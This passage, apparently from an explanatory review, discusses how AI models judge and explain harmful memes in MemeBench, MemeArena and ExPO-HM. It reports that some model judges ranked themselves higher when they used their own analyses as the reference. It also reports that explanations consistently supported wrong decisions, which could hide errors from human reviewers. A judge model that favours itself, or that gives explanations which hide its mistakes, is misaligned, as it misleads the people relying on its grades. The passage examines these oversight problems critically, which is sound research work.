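In *MemeBench*, Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote the checklists from people's explanations, was one of the two judges, and ranked first among the models tested. Wang and colleagues checked the judging by having two people grade 150 model answers with the same checklists. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

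The two models' combined verdict agreed with the human verdict almost as closely as the two people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.81 versus 0.84). If everyone passed about half of the 150 answers, this would mean agreement on about 136 answers in the first case and 138 in the second.

Gemini doesn't seem to have favoured itself as a judge. It passed 62.8% of its own explanations, while GPT-5.1, the other judge, passed 72.7% of them. But Gemini graded all 26 models more strictly than GPT-5.1 did, so its lead over other models is more informative than its pass rate. It led OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol by 20.3 points when Gemini judged and by 17.6 when GPT-5.1 did. Gemini favouring itself could explain the 2.7-point difference, but so could GPT-5.1 equally well by favouring another OpenAI model.

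The kappa figures measure only whether the judges apply the checklists as people do. If Gemini had slightly changed the meaning of an explanation when it wrote the checklist, the judges and the human graders would have applied the same faulty checklist. The best evidence that such errors were not serious is that people who explained the memes without seeing the checklists passed far more often than Gemini did.

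In *MemeArena*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) also used the models being tested as judges, but for a task with no single correct answer. They asked 15 models how a harmful meme would look to different viewers. In one meme, Donald Trump gives an absurd reason for doubting official advice on masks. A policy expert might worry that it politicises public health, while someone who knows little about politics might take it as a joke.

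For each meme, GPT-4o invented three viewers, whose backgrounds were closely related, somewhat related or unrelated to the subject. Each model analysed the meme from all three viewpoints. Four of the models then took turns merging the analyses into a shared guideline, and used it to judge which of two competing analyses was better. The study converted the results into ratings like those in chess, where the probability that model a beats model b depends on their ratings, R:

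P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a) / 400))

Four of the ranked models were also judges. Gemini 2 came first with a score of 1448, Qwen2.5-VL-32B came second, Step-1o came eighth, and GPT-4o scored 1054. At those scores, Gemini 2 should beat GPT-4o about 91% of the time.

Without the shared guideline, at least one judge was biased. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B used its own analysis as the reference, it ranked itself higher and Gemini 2 lower than the judges' joint vote did. The agreement between its ranking and the joint vote was 0.68, where 1 is perfect. With the shared guideline, its agreement rose to 0.97, and the average for all four judges rose from 0.89 to 0.98.

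These figures show that the judges agreed more with one another, which is unsurprising when they share a reference, but not that they were right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system may spread "shared misconceptions". The viewpoints also came from a model, so a contestant could do well by matching GPT-4o's stereotype of a policy expert. Asking real people with those backgrounds to interpret the memes would be a better test. All the memes were harmful, so the study can't show whether a model would invent harm in an innocent one.

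### Do explanations help people catch errors?

A person could review a model's labels more easily if the model explained them. But Xu and colleagues found that training a model to explain its decisions can make those decisions less accurate. Mei and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off with ExPO-HM. They first trained a model with a policy manual that describes types of attack and target. They then trained it to write an explanation followed by a decision, starting with these detailed categories and later adding the simpler question of whether a meme is hateful.

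During practice, the model earned a reward for correct decisions and an extra reward for making them confidently. It lost points for confident mistakes. The researchers measured confidence by the entropy of the decision d, given the explanation e and the meme x:

H = −Σ p(d | e, x) × log p(d | e, x)

With two possible decisions, H is about 0.69 when the model is evenly split and about 0.06 when it is 99% sure.

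The method raised the macro-F1 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Hateful Memes to 81.1, compared with 75.0 for training on labels alone and 74.5 for a more ordinary way of training it to explain first. It also raised the F1 score for identifying the type of attack to 75.6, from 61.2 with the ordinary method. A reviewer might find the type of attack more useful than a bare "hateful" label, because it helps determine which rule applies.

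Human raters found the explanations only moderately helpful for understanding why a meme was hateful or harmless. They gave ExPO-HM's explanations an average of 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.6 for the ordinary method. They also judged that all of ExPO-HM's explanations supported the decisions that followed.

That perfect consistency could make errors harder to catch. The model gets roughly one meme in five wrong, so unless the rated sample happened to contain no mistakes, its explanations supported its wrong decisions too. Reviewers who checked only whether the explanation fitted the decision would miss every error. Similarly, explanations of figurative memes usually matched the model's label even when they missed what the poster meant.

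The model's confidence might not help much either. Its average entropy was 0.019 for correct decisions and 0.048 for wrong ones. Mei and colleagues call this a clear separation, but both values are typical of a model that assigns at least 99% probability to its answer. A system that sent only uncertain cases to a person would probably miss most mistakes.

No published study appears to have tested whether explanations help reviewers catch a model's errors on memes. Mei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Calabrese and others in which structured explanations made moderators faster, but faster moderators may also approve more mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving moderators the same memes with no help, with the model's decision alone, or with the decision and an explanation. The memes should include many that the model misread, and the main measure should be how many of the model's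 wrong decisions the moderators overturned.

The benefit would probably depend on the type of error. GPT-4's explanation of the theatre drawing put the empty seat behind a pole, and anyone looking at the drawing could see there was no pole. A reviewer who had never heard of Zhuge Liang couldn't check an explanation of the Oscar meme just by looking at the image, and would need a source for the story of the funeral or a colleague who knew the novel.
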